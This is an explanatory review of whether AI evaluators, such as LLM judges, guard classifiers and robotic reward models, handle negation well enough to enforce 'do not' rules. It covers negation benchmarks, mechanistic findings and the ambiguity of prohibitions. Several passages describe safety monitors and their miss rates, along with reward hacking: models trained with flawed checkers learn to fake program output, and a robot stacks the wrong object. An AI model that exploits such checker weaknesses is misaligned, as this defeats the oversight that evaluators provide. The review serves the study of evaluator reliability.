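# Do evaluator models understand negation well enough to enforce prohibitions?

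## What does checking a "do not" instruction involve?

An evaluator model is an AI model that judges whether text, images or behaviour meet a stated rule or goal. Developers use evaluators to screen what chatbots write, stop software agents from running dangerous commands, choose training data and score robots. Many of the rules are prohibitions: do not share a customer's address, do not delete files outside the project, do not touch the knife. To enforce a prohibition, an evaluator has to read the negated sentence correctly, recognise the forbidden thing when it occurs, and report it. Both language models and image models have a record of mishandling the word "not", so it is unclear how far developers can trust them to enforce prohibitions.

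### The kinds of evaluator and how they score

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to give verdicts on text or on an agent's record of actions. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) writes it as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item being judged, C is its context, and ŷ is the verdict. The judge gathers no other evidence, so the verdict can depend only on x and C. Some judges grade one item at a time, and others pick the better of two. The second method suits prohibitions poorly because both candidates may have broken the rule.

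A guard model is a classifier that screens inputs or outputs against a safety policy. Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern. As *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes it, the prompt lists the hazards, and the model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and names the categories violated. Newer guards accept user-written rules. *AdaGuard* (2026) returns the set of rules broken, while some competing guards return only a pass or a fail. The guard in *HazardAuditor* (2026) reads the recorded trace of an agent operating a computer, writes out its reasons and ends with "safe" or "unsafe". A guard of this kind differs from an LLM judge mainly in the job it does.

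The usual evaluator for robots is a robotic reward model, which scores behaviour against a task description, typically from video. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 114 methods in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* and found that models with this name measure quite different things: whether the task is done, how far along it is, which of two attempts is better, or how many seconds remain. None of these is quite the same as checking whether the robot ever did something forbidden.

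Evaluators that work from images mostly follow one of two designs. One is the dual-encoder model, of which OpenAI's CLIP is the best known. It uses one network to turn the image into a vector (a list of numbers) and another to do the same for the text. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, u·v / (|u||v|), which is high when they point in similar directions. A developer can use the score as a reward or count anything above a threshold as a match. The whole sentence has to fit into one vector, and "not" is only one of the words that shape it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, took recordings of game-playing agents carrying out an instruction and found that the similarity scores stayed high when they changed the instruction to "do not do" the same thing.

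A generative vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in words. The developer can ask it a question, let it reason first, and then read off a "yes", a grade from 1 to 5, or the probability it gives to the word "yes". The model can also take in a long written policy. *SafeVision* (2025) compares its own guard, which is built on a generative model, with two image guards built on CLIP. The CLIP guards cover five and six fixed categories of harm and lack a full policy definition, while SafeVision covers ten and has one. A model that can take in a rule may still apply it incorrectly.

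### The logical form of a prohibition

Let P be the forbidden state of affairs, say "the knife is to the left of the plate", and let an episode run from time 0 to time T. The prohibition holds if P is false throughout:

for every t in [0, T], not P(t)

The corresponding goal, to get the knife to the left of the plate, needs only one moment:

for some t in [0, T], P(t)

The two formulas are exact negations of each other, but they take different evidence to establish. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) describes two monitors watching a running system, one waiting for a good state and the other guarding against a bad one. Each can stop when its state arrives, because nothing that happens later can change the result. Until then, the answer is neither true nor false, and the logic in the paper has a third value, "?", for this case. For a prohibition on a system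 that is still running, this logic can return "false" but never "true", because the knife may have stayed on the right for an hour and still move in the next second. A single frame can prove a violation, but an evaluator can conclude that the prohibition was kept only after the episode ends, and only if its evidence covers the whole episode.

Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens. All 15 of the practical agent policies that *Agentproof* (2026) examined are safety properties, and *ProbGuard* (2025) writes its rules for household robots and self-driving cars as conditions that must hold at all times along every possible path. Fred Schneider showed in a classic result that safety properties are the kind of rule a monitor can enforce by watching a system run, and *VIGIL* (2026) builds on that result.

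A "do not" instruction should also be checked as a hard constraint, not as part of a total or average score. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026) describes a planner for robots that move among people. The planner adds up a penalty for distance from the goal over the route, so good steps can make up for a poor one. The minimum distance from each person is a hard constraint, which must hold at every step and for every person nearby. Scoring a prohibition by adding up or averaging over the episode would let good steps make up for a violation.

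### Four steps, and an error at each

Suppose a robot lays a table under the rule "do not put the knife to the left of the plate", and a camera records it for 30 seconds. At second 12 the robot sets the knife down to the left of the plate. At second 18 it moves the knife to the right of the plate, where it stays. The robot broke the rule. To find that out, an evaluator has to read what the rule forbids, detect it in the recording, combine the detections over the full 30 seconds, and turn the result into a verdict.

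Reading the rule means extracting the condition (knife, left of, plate) and registering that the rule forbids it. An evaluator with affirmation bias, the tendency to treat "no X" as if it said "X", takes the condition as the goal, so it finds the knife on the left at second 12 and passes the episode as a success. The wording is also ambiguous, for example about whose left the rule means, but that is a separate problem. Misreadings are serious because they recur in every episode that the rule governs. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured a similar effect using an access policy for software agents that covers 124,416 possible situations. Deleting a single rule from the checker's copy changed between 2.3% and 10.1% of all decisions, depending on the rule.

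Once the evaluator has read the rule correctly, it must **detect** any violation by comparing the rule's condition with the evidence at each moment. The camera faces the robot from across the table, so a knife on the robot's left appears on the right of the picture, and an evaluator that goes by position in the picture misses the violation. It could also mistake the knife for a fork or lose sight of it behind the robot's arm.

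To check a finished recording, an evaluator has to combine its judgments of every second. The robot followed the rule only if P was false at second 1, at second 2, and so on to the end. An evaluator that looks only at the last frame will pass this episode, because the knife ended up on the right. An evaluator that samples a frame every ten seconds will also pass it, because the violation falls between seconds 10 and 20. One that averages its judgments will rate the robot 80% compliant, even though compliance with this rule is all or nothing.

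Checking every frame also increases the chance of a false alarm. If an evaluator wrongly detects the knife on the left in 1% of frames, and its mistakes are independent, then over 300 frames without a violation it will raise at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Neighbouring frames look alike, so real mistakes cluster and the true figure would be lower. Designers will still be tempted to require several detections in a row, which would make the evaluator miss brief violations.

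Gaps in the evidence also matter at this step. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) models four ways observations can go wrong between a system and its monitor: they may repeat, swap places, disappear or change their content. Repeats and swaps don't affect a plain prohibition, because whether something ever happened does not depend on the order of the record. A lost observation can hide a violation but cannot create a false one, while a corrupted observation can do either. A camera probably loses observations most often because its view is blocked. The sensible output then is "cannot tell", which none of the 27 robot evaluators that Liang and colleagues tested can give.

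**Verdict.** The evaluator has established that the knife was on the left. It answers "yes", but the program that receives the answer counts "yes" as a pass. This mistake is plausible because labels differ from one evaluator to the next. To compare guard models, *AdaGuard* had to convert one guard's "controversial" and "unsafe", another's pass or fail, and a third's category codes to a common scale.

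Exceptions cause subtler problems at this step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews a coding agent's actions before they run. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger, such as a deletion or an overwritten history, but misjudged whether something the user had said earlier amounted to permission.

In the knife example, all four errors produce the same wrong verdict, "kept", so an accuracy figure cannot show which one occurred. Errors can also cancel out. If an evaluator ignores the "not" and passes its answer to a program that has the labels reversed, the final verdict will be correct by accident.

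### Missed violations and false alarms

A missed violation is a broken rule that the evaluator passes as kept. A false alarm is a kept rule that it reports as broken. The miss rate is the share of broken cases that the evaluator passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of kept cases that it flags. These names avoid the term "false positive", which the literature uses for both errors. In research on training, it usually means that a checker accepted a bad output, which is a missed violation. For Anthropic's classifier, it means that the classifier blocked a harmless action, which is a false alarm.

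When an evaluator blocks actions, a missed violation is the worse error in any single case, because deleted files may be gone for good, while a blocked agent usually finds another way. But harmless actions vastly outnumber dangerous ones, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Anthropic uses a fast filter, followed by a slower reasoning stage that reviews whatever the filter flags. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a small set of 52 real overreaching ones. Adding the second stage reduced the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of overreaching actions missed to 17%.

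Accepting more misses to get fewer alarms can be reasonable, because people who face constant alarms stop reading them and miss violations themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands, one of which was plainly dangerous. The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who saw it early caught it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

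Errors matter less when an evaluator is used to filter data. A missed violation leaves a bad example in the collection, and a false alarm throws out a good one, which matters little if there are plenty more. The evaluator's scores don't need to be well calibrated, as long as episodes that followed the rule rank above those that broke it. False alarms do more harm when they are concentrated in one kind of case. For example, a filter that flags every episode with a knife in it would remove all the examples of knives being handled properly.

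Missed violations do the most harm during training, because the system being trained learns to do whatever scores well. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic with a deliberately broken checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models stopped using that format and caught up. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write fake program output, and their real accuracy fell to almost zero. Robots show a similar pattern. In *CriticHack* (2026), training on a learned visual reward raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong object from 20% to 69% in one arrangement of a task, because stacking the wrong object looked like progress.

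There is contrary evidence. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment on school mathematics in which wrongly rejecting good answers did more damage than wrongly accepting bad ones. The errors in that experiment were random, however, and Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, conclude from 58 studies that this makes most of the difference. A model cannot learn to trigger a random error. Random errors mainly shrink the gap in average reward between good and bad behaviour, by the factor

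J = 1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate

Learning slows as J falls towards zero, stops at zero, and reverses below it. An evaluator that always ignored the word "not" would pass every violation and flag every episode without one. Both error rates would be 1 and J would be −1, so the system under training would learn to do the forbidden thing. Real evaluators are unlikely to be that consistent, but even occasional misreadings of "not" follow a pattern that the system can learn to exploit during training.

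### Understanding, obeying and noticing

Three easily confused abilities bear on prohibitions. Understanding a negated sentence means knowing which situations make it true. For example, "the knife is not to the left of the plate" is true exactly when "the knife is to the left of the plate" is false. Obeying a prohibition means not doing what it forbids. Noticing a violation means judging, from a rule and a record of what another system did, whether that system broke the rule.

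A system can often obey a prohibition, understand it, or detect violations of it without being able to do the other two. A robot that never moves obeys a rule against putting the knife to the left of the plate without understanding it. A chatbot may correctly explain what an instruction forbids and then do it later in the same response, because producing text and explaining a rule are different tasks. An evaluator may understand the knife rule but miss a violation because it looked only at the last frame. It may also detect violations without handling negation if an engineer has rewritten the rule as "report any moment when the knife is to the left of the plate".

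Evidence about one of these abilities therefore doesn't show whether a model has the others. A test in which a model must choose the right caption for a picture with no knife in it measures understanding, but a model could do very well on it and still miss six seconds of prohibited content in a 30-second video. A study of chatbots that use a word they were told to avoid measures obedience, and they might still be good at spotting that word in someone else's text.

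## Do language models process the word "not" correctly?

An evaluator that misreads "not" makes a mistake before it looks at any evidence. Researchers have tested language models on negated sentences since 2019, and the early results were very poor. Newer models do far better on some tests, but in one from October 2026 they often gave the same answer to a question with and without "not". Results depend heavily on whether the task is to complete a negated sentence, answer a negated question or judge whether a negated statement is true. An evaluator mostly does the last of these.

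### Early tests

*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) compared language models' predictions for a missing word in factual statements with and without a negation. One of the models, Google's BERT (2018), completed both "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ..." with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability in the negated sentence. The test had 42,867 negated statements in eight groups. In six of the groups, the larger version of BERT ranked the candidate words in much the same order with and without the negation, with a correlation between 0.85 and 0.89. Some of BERT's answers to negated statements were sensible. For example, its top prediction for the owner of Lexus was Toyota, and its top prediction for a company that does not own Lexus was Ferrari.

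Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences are too rare in training text. Negation itself is common. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) cites counts of 28% of sentences in books and about 9% in Wikipedia. But any particular negative fact is rare, because few people write down what birds cannot do. Kassner and Schütze also trained BERT from scratch on an artificial set of facts, half of them negative. It memorised them but completed only 20% of new sentences correctly, whether affirmative or negative. After further training on sentences labelled true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly. So a network of this design could learn how "not" affects the truth of simple sentences, but it did not learn this from predicting missing words.

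*What BERT is not* (2019) tested whether BERT gave a higher probability to the true or the false ending of a sentence. BERT always gave the true ending the higher probability in affirmative sentences such as "A robin is a ..." ("bird" over "tree"), and always gave the false ending the higher probability in negative sentences such as "A robin is not a ...". Ettinger also tested 16 other items, some of which were things a person might say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy". Among the negative sentences, the larger BERT gave the true ending the higher probability in all of the natural ones and none of the unnatural ones, such as one about vitamins not being very bad. Sixteen items are very few, and Ettinger thought the natural sentences were probably just more common in the training text. But the contrast is large enough to be a reason for caution about tests built from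 unnatural sentences.

Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, reported that larger models did worse. They turned nine datasets into multiple-choice tests and reversed the instructions, so that "Generate the correct answer" became "Generate the incorrect answer". They tried OpenAI's GPT-3 in four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). The larger the model, the lower it tended to score on the reversed instructions. The average over the original and reversed versions stayed near 50% at every size, and this explains the trend. A model that takes no notice of the reversal picks the same option both times. If it gets a share *a* of the original questions right, it gets 1 − *a* of the reversed ones right, and the average is

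(a + (1 − a)) / 2 = 1/2

whatever *a* is. Larger models knew more of the answers, so *a* rose and 1 − *a* fell. They ignored the reversal about as thoroughly as small models did, which is bad enough, but their grasp of it was not getting worse. The reversed instructions also did not contain the word "not". They contained "incorrect", "inappropriate" or "unnatural". Three 13-year-olds who did a sample of the tasks still averaged about 31 points more than the best of the methods that Jang and colleagues tried.

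Judging whether statements are true or false is closer to an evaluator's work. In *This is not a Dataset*, García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023) generated 381,300 short statements from WordNet, a database of relations between English words, and had models label each one true or false. "Bills are never part of birds" is false, and "Bills are never part of human bodies" is true. Models not trained to follow instructions labelled nearly every statement true. Many models with that training instead tended to label a statement false if it contained a negation. Google's Flan-T5 correctly labelled 96% of the negated statements built from real relations, nearly all of which are false, but only 6% of those built from mismatched words, which are true.

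In an evaluator, the second habit would produce false alarms. Given the statement "the robot did not touch the knife", the model would answer "false" whatever the robot had done, so it would catch every violation but also flag every episode without one.

The statements in this dataset are also odd. Two English speakers checked a sample. One thought 20% of the sentences were things a person might say, and the other thought 46% were. The models also had to answer without working through the problem first.

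### What has changed since

Larger models now seem to handle negation better. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3 and related models on six sets of negation problems and found that larger models did no better than smaller ones, or did worse. Only training models to follow instructions weakened this pattern. But in the 2026 results below, Google's Gemma 3 improves steadily from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters.

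Better prompts can help too, though unevenly. Barreto and Jana (2025), in *This is not a Disimprovement*, used prompts that warned models about negation or gave them a suitable persona. Overall accuracy rose by at most 3.17%, but accuracy on negated items with a distractor, the kind Flan-T5 failed on, rose by up to 25.14%. Within a model family, accuracy was more closely related to how much attention a model gave negation words than to its size.

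Negation also lowers models' scores in Korean, as Jung, So and colleagues found when they tested 47 models on Korean sentences in *Thunder-KoNUBench*.

### The same answer with and without "not"

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) repeated the kind of test that Kassner and Schütze had used, but with full questions and current models. They took questions from six existing benchmarks: two on factual knowledge (PopQA and RippleEdits), two on reasoning about invented worlds (PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds), and two on pictures (GQA and PTR). A program inserted a negation into each question and changed nothing else, so "What is the capital of India?" became "What is not the capital of India?" Other versions used "isn't", "never" and "by no means".

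OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna then checked all 126,756 pairs for grammar, for ambiguity, and for whether the negation applied to the whole question. It rejected 17% of them. Most of the rejected pairs used "never", which adds a reference to time that the original question did not have. Yoon and colleagues kept about half of the remaining 105,048 pairs for the final test.

Each model received three scores. Accuracy is the share of the original questions that it answered correctly. The answer change rate is the share of those correctly answered questions on which the negation changed its answer. The category preservation rate is the share of those changed answers that are still the right kind of thing, such as a city for a question about capitals.

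Across eight models, each model repeated its original answer in 37.4% to 71.1% of cases and changed it in the rest. GPT-5.6 Luna got 52.3% of the original questions right and repeated its answer in 52.0% of those cases. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 got 54.3% right and repeated its answer in 39.7% of those cases. The table gives their results for each source of questions, with repetition calculated as 100 minus the answer change rate.

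| Source of questions | GPT-5.6 Luna: answer repeated | GPT-5.6 Luna: changed answer of the right kind | Claude Sonnet 5: answer repeated | Claude Sonnet 5: changed answer of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts) | 44.7% | 92.3% | 33.7% | 98.4% |
| RippleEdits (facts) | 56.4% | 89.5% | 49.0% | 97.0% |
| PhantomWiki (reasoning) | 60.9% | 95.4% | 33.0% | 87.3% |
| SynthWorlds (reasoning) | 68.4% | 100.0% | 65.1% | 92.1% |
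| GQA (pictures) | 38.6% | 97.5% | 26.3% | 97.9% |
| PTR (pictures) | 42.9% | 98.4% | 31.4% | 99.4% |
| Average | 52.0% | 95.5% | 39.7% | 95.3% |

Gemma 3 27B, an open model, had the lowest repetition rate, 37.4%, although it got fewer of the original questions right than either commercial model. The 4-billion-parameter version repeated 60.9% of its answers. Size therefore matters within the Gemma family, but general ability does not predict the repetition rate very well across families.

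GPT-5.6 Luna also graded the answers, including its own. Three of the researchers graded a sample of 240 examples, and their majority verdict matched the model's in 96% of decisions. The sample included only answers from Gemma 3 12B, so the check does not cover how GPT-5.6 Luna graded itself. A serious bias seems unlikely, though, because it is easy to tell that two answers are both "Madrid".

### From "Madrid" to "Paris"

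Yoon and colleagues studied what happens inside a model, mainly Gemma 3 12B, starting with cases in which it did give a suitable alternative. A language model passes the prompt through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from one word's position to another's, and small units called neurons then transform that information. The model forms its answer at the last position in the prompt. The researchers ran the model on a question with and without the "not", copied selected internal values from one run into the other, and measured how far this moved the model's preference from one answer towards the other.

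In the early layers, the "not" in "What is not the capital of Spain?" mainly affects the category words, "the capital of", which set the kind of answer. In the middle layers, its influence passes from those words, and from others in the prompt, to the last position. Very little passes directly from "not" to the last position. Swapping that direct connection moved the model's preference by 1.3%, compared with about 22% for the connection from the category words.

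The word "not" changes the model's internal vector at the last position in nearly the same direction whether the question is about a capital or the colour of a shirt. The average cosine similarity between a single change and the mean change was 0.85. The change can therefore hardly contain the alternative answer. It acts as a general sign that the question is negated, which Yoon and colleagues call the negation signal. When they subtracted this signal from the vector, the original answer came back in up to 48.6% of cases.

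In later layers, the signal weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Some attention heads help retrieve the answer by attending to "Spain", and they attend to it less when "not" is present. In one such head, the share of attention on words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model went on to change its answer. Other heads attend more to "the capital of" and raise the scores of cities in general, so the model still answers with a city.

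A fairly small group of neurons then picks out one city by promoting particular candidates, in this example "Paris". These neurons tend to favour the same few candidates whatever the original answer was. The model makes "Madrid" less likely, keeps cities available and leans towards a stock alternative, without using the fact that Madrid is the capital to rule it out. Some psychologists describe people as first representing the affirmative content and then using it to work out what to exclude.

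In Gemma 3 12B, resetting just five attention heads and 256 neurons to the values they had without the "not" restored the original answer in 56% of cases. This is good evidence that these components do much of the model's processing of negation. Removing the negation signal had a much weaker effect in the Llama and Qwen models the researchers also examined, so this explanation is less certain outside the Gemma family.

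### Why models repeat confident answers

Yoon and colleagues found that the more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer when the question was negated. This is the opposite of what one would expect, since an obvious answer should be the easiest to rule out.

The mechanism suggests why. Suppose that without the "not", "Madrid" leads "Paris" by *g* on the model's internal scale, and that the "not" shifts the comparison by *d* towards "Paris". The model changes its answer only if

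d > g

A shift of 8 changes the answer from "Madrid" to "Paris" if "Madrid" leads by 6, but not if it leads by 10. A system that used the original answer to decide what to exclude would not have this problem, however large the lead. In the failed cases, the shift was present but too small. The attention head described above cut its attention to words like "Spain" from 38% to 17%, compared with a cut to 9% in successful cases.

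The stock alternative causes a second kind of failure when it is the answer that the negation rules out. If a model's stock answer is Paris, the neurons that help it answer "What is not the capital of Spain?" make it more likely to get "What is not the capital of France?" wrong. Yoon and colleagues compared questions whose original answer was also the model's most common answer under negation with the remaining questions. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, the model repeated the original answer more often in the first group.

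Part of this explanation remains unproven. When the researchers strengthened the relevant changes in cases where Gemma 3 12B had repeated itself, it still gave the original answer 58% of the time. In all four models, they also failed to find that the heads that fetch the answer supported it more strongly in failed cases than in successful ones. Confidence is associated with repetition, but the source of the extra support is unclear. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation. As Yoon and colleagues summarise it, models have a working negation mechanism, but a shortcut in the late layers can override it. Both explanations could be true. Yoon and colleagues still based a training method on the first one, and it reduced repetition considerably.

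### Naming an alternative and checking an absence

An evaluator rarely has to do what these questions require. The question about Spain has thousands of correct answers, and the difficulty is in avoiding the one the model would produce first. Under the rule "do not put the knife to the left of the plate", an evaluator only has to decide from the evidence whether the knife was ever to the left of the plate, without having to think of another place for it. So we can't infer from the 52% repetition rate what share of violations GPT-5.6 Luna would miss.

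A weaker conclusion does carry over, I.e. that a "not" can lose out to a strong expectation.

An evaluator also has expectations, such as that an agent with a clean record has followed the rules again. These might outweigh a negated rule in the same way, but no one has tested this on evaluators.

The questions are also very strange, since people rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain. A person might take the "not" for a slip, and a chatbot trained extensively to make sense of badly typed requests may do the same. The effect of confidence fits this reading too, because a model that is surer of the expected answer has more reason to treat the "not" as a mistake. Yoon and colleagues used a model to screen the questions and told it to accept unusual ones as long as they were grammatical. They report no answers from people for comparison. Ettinger's examples about smokers and vitamins also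 support this reading.

The oddness of the questions probably does not explain every failure. If models treated the "not" as a typing error, the negation signal would have no obvious function, yet it was still active in the failed cases. But "Do not touch the knife" is an ordinary English sentence, and models have been trained on many like it, so results from questions that no one asks are likely to overstate how often a model would misread a plainly worded prohibition.

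### Tests that require a judgment

*CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) is a test that comes closer to checking a rule against a record. Paid workers chose Wikipedia passages containing a negation and made three edited versions of each: one reworded the negation, one changed what it applied to, and one replaced it with an affirmative statement. The workers then wrote questions about what the negation in the original passage implied, and answered them for all four versions. Nearly all the answers are "yes", "no" or "don't know". The third kind of edit changed the answer to 78% of the questions, so a model that ignores negations would get at least one version of most questions wrong. People got 91% of the questions right, and 81% on a stricter score that requires the right answer for every version of the passage. The best model at the time scored 73% and 42%.

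Some of that gap comes from errors unrelated to negation. For example, one passage describes Disraeli's family as "of no great distinction", and the question is whether a biography exploring his middle-class upbringing would have flattered him. A model could process the negation correctly and still be wrong about what he would have found flattering.

The newer scores on this test come from Tan and Blanco (2026), who used models of up to 3 billion parameters, much smaller than the usual LLM judge. Their standard version of BERT, after training on the test's own examples, got 46.8% of questions right and 2.2% on the stricter score. It did about equally well on negative prefixes and suffixes ("unable", "careless"), single words ("not", "forbid") and phrases ("no longer"). Rules use all of these, so an evaluator has to handle "without" and "rather than" as well as "not".

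*Thunder-NUBench* (So et al., 2025) tests whether a model can pick a sentence's true negation from four options. The wrong options are a paraphrase, a sentence that negates only part of the original, and a sentence that contradicts the original without being its negation. The last distinction matters for prohibitions. "The knife is to the right of the plate" contradicts "the knife is to the left of the plate", but both are false if the knife is behind the plate. If the rule is not to put the knife to the left of the plate, an evaluator that confuses the two would wrongly report a violation when the knife is behind the plate or in the drawer.

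Whether a negated statement is true can also depend on how the reader treats missing information. Under a closed-world reading, anything the record does not establish counts as false. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tests whether models can follow whichever reading the prompt specifies, with negations nested to different depths. Evaluators face this issue when a log is incomplete. If the log has no entry for a deletion, "the agent did not delete the file" is true under a closed-world reading but undetermined under a more cautious one.

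The wording of a negation affects models' accuracy even when the meaning stays the same. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) includes pairs of problems that express one negation either as a prefix or with the word "not", as in "unlikely" and "not likely". The two forms produced "dramatically different accuracy". A model that fully understood the negation should be equally accurate on both.

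Reasoning before answering helps some models handle negation. In a logic test from July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini solved 98.9% of the problems in their basic form but was consistent across the reworded versions of only 60.3% of them. It scored 94% to 100% on simple rephrasings, 84.6% on double negations, and 72.4% when "if A then B" became "if not B then not A". More reasoning effort raised its consistency to 85.4%, and o4-mini, an OpenAI model built for reasoning, reached 96.9%. More effort didn't help the larger GPT-5.4 overall, because it improved on nested negations but got worse on problems with words like "all" and "some".

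These results are much better than the repetition rates in Yoon and colleagues' test, though the models and tasks differ. Yoon and colleagues do not say whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned before they answered, so it is unclear how many of the repeated answers a little reasoning would have prevented.

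## What does a prohibition cover when its wording is ambiguous?

An evaluator can detect every "not" in a rule and still misjudge which words it applies to. For example, readers may disagree about whether "do not delete files and send email" forbids sending email. An evaluator makes a mistake when it misses the only correct reading of a rule. When a rule supports two readings, the evaluator may apply one without reporting the ambiguity. This fault is harder to notice because the verdict looks like any other.

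### Scope and focus

*SEM 2012 Shared Task* (Morante and Blanco, 2012) set out the standard way to mark up negation, for a competition among programs that analyse it. The cue is the word, phrase or part of a word that expresses the negation, such as "never", "no longer" or the "un-" in "unable". The scope is the part of the meaning that the cue negates. In "John had never said as much before", it is everything except "never". The focus is the part of the scope that the sentence most prominently negates. In "The government didn't release the UFO files until 2008", the focus is "until 2008", so a reader concludes that the government did release the files.

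The focus of a rule, meaning the part that is stressed, affects what the reader takes to be allowed. "Do not send the report by email" forbids emailing the report wherever the focus falls. If the focus is "by email", the rule suggests that the agent may send the report by post instead. If the focus is "the report", it suggests that other documents may go by email.

The scheme also marks the negated event, but only where the sentence presents something as a fact. "John never said so" has a negated event because it states that something did not happen, while "Do not delete files" has none because it doesn't state what happened. *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models* (2024) notes that the guidelines also exclude negated verbs in the future tense. The standard scheme therefore suits statements of fact better than prohibitions. Its texts were Sherlock Holmes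 stories and newspaper articles.

The programs in the competition identified cues much more accurately than scope or focus. The best scores were about 92 for cues, 72 for scope and 58 for focus, where 100 means finding every item with no mistakes. Only one team attempted focus. These programs long predate today's language models, so only the order of difficulty is still relevant.

### "Do not delete files and send email"

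A rule against deleting files and sending email could prohibit each action, or it could prohibit only doing both. Under the second reading, the agent can do either one alone.

| What the agent did | If the rule bars each action | If the rule bars only the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Kept | Kept |
| Deleted files only | Broken | Kept |
| Sent email only | Broken | Kept |
| Both | Broken | Broken |

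If the author meant to prohibit each action and the evaluator assumes that only doing both is prohibited, it will miss the violations in the two middle rows. The opposite mistake produces false alarms in the same rows. On a third reading, the instruction forbids deleting the files and requires sending the email.

Grammar cannot settle what an ambiguous prohibition covers, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024). A federal law lets some drug offenders escape a mandatory minimum sentence. One condition is that the offender "does not have" (A) more than 4 criminal history points, (B) a prior 3-point offense, and (C) a prior 2-point violent offense. Mark Pulsifer, who faced at least 15 years, had A and B but not C, and argued that only having all three disqualified him. Seven appeals courts had split four to three on the issue. The Supreme Court ruled against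 him, six to three, holding that any one of the three was disqualifying.

The majority accepted that both readings were grammatical. "Don't drink and drive" bars doing both together, while a hospital's instruction not to "eat, drink, and smoke" before surgery bars each of the three. People can tell which reading is meant because they know that driving sober is safe and eating just before surgery is not. In Pulsifer's case, the majority relied partly on arithmetic. Anyone with a 3-point offense and a 2-point offense has at least 5 points, so if only the combination counted, condition A would have no effect.

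Writing "or" instead of "and" doesn't always remove the ambiguity. "Do not delete files or send email" most naturally bars both actions. But the U.S. Supreme Court imagined a chef who places an order if the restaurant "does not have meat, produce, or bread", and that chef presumably orders when any one of them runs out, not only when all three do.

An evaluator therefore needs some idea of a rule's purpose. Reading private records and posting on a public website may both be routine for a software agent, and risk a leak only when it does both. A rule against reading records "and" posting online would then prohibit only the combination, like the rule about drinking and driving. Deleting files can do harm by itself, so a rule against deleting files "and" doing something else probably prohibits deletion on its own too.

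### Quantities and reasons

"All doors must not be open" can mean that every door must be shut or that at least one must be. If one of three doors is open, the agent has broken the rule on the first reading and kept it on the second. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026), a paper on turning formal mathematics into readable sentences, describes the same ambiguity in "every number is not even". Its unambiguous alternatives include "it is not the case that every number is even" and "every number is odd". The door rule could similarly be written as "at least one door must be shut" or "no door may be open", depending on which is meant.

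Linguists call a reading that follows the order of the words the surface reading, and one that reverses it the inverse reading. The surface reading of the rule about doors is that every door must be shut. But the inverse reading can be the natural one. People usually take "all that glitters is not gold" to mean that some things that glitter aren't gold, rather than that none of them are.

The word "a" can also make a prohibition ambiguous. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) gives two readings of "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area". The surface reading is that each rover can stay out of all hazardous areas. The inverse reading is that there is one particular hazardous area that all the rovers can stay out of. A rover that avoided a crater but drove into quicksand might satisfy only the inverse reading.

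The instruction "Do not stop because the light is red" is ambiguous. If "because the light is red" lies outside the scope of "not", the red light is the reason for not stopping, and any stop breaks the rule. If the clause lies inside the scope and is also the focus, the rule forbids only stops made for that reason. A driver who stops at the red light to let a child cross breaks the rule on the first reading but not on the second. To apply the second reading, an evaluator has to know why the driver stopped, which a video may not show.

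### Exceptions and permissions

"Do not delete files unless the user confirms" forbids the agent from deleting files without the user's confirmation. An agent that gets confirmation but leaves the files alone still complies with the rule. Most readers will also reasonably infer that a confirmed deletion is allowed, although another rule might still forbid it.

A prohibition can be ambiguous about which actions its exception covers. In "do not delete files or send email unless the user confirms", the exception may apply to both actions or only to sending email. An agent that deletes a file after the user confirms follows the rule under the first reading but breaks it under the second.

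"Except" exempts whatever it names from the rest of the statement. A passage in Ravichander and colleagues' CondaQA dataset describes a fire that destroyed nearly all of a musician's possessions "with the exception of" a guitar and a car, and the reader has to infer that the guitar survived. Likewise, "do not delete anything except the logs" leaves the agent free to delete the logs. An evaluator that read this as an order to delete them would wrongly flag an agent that kept them.

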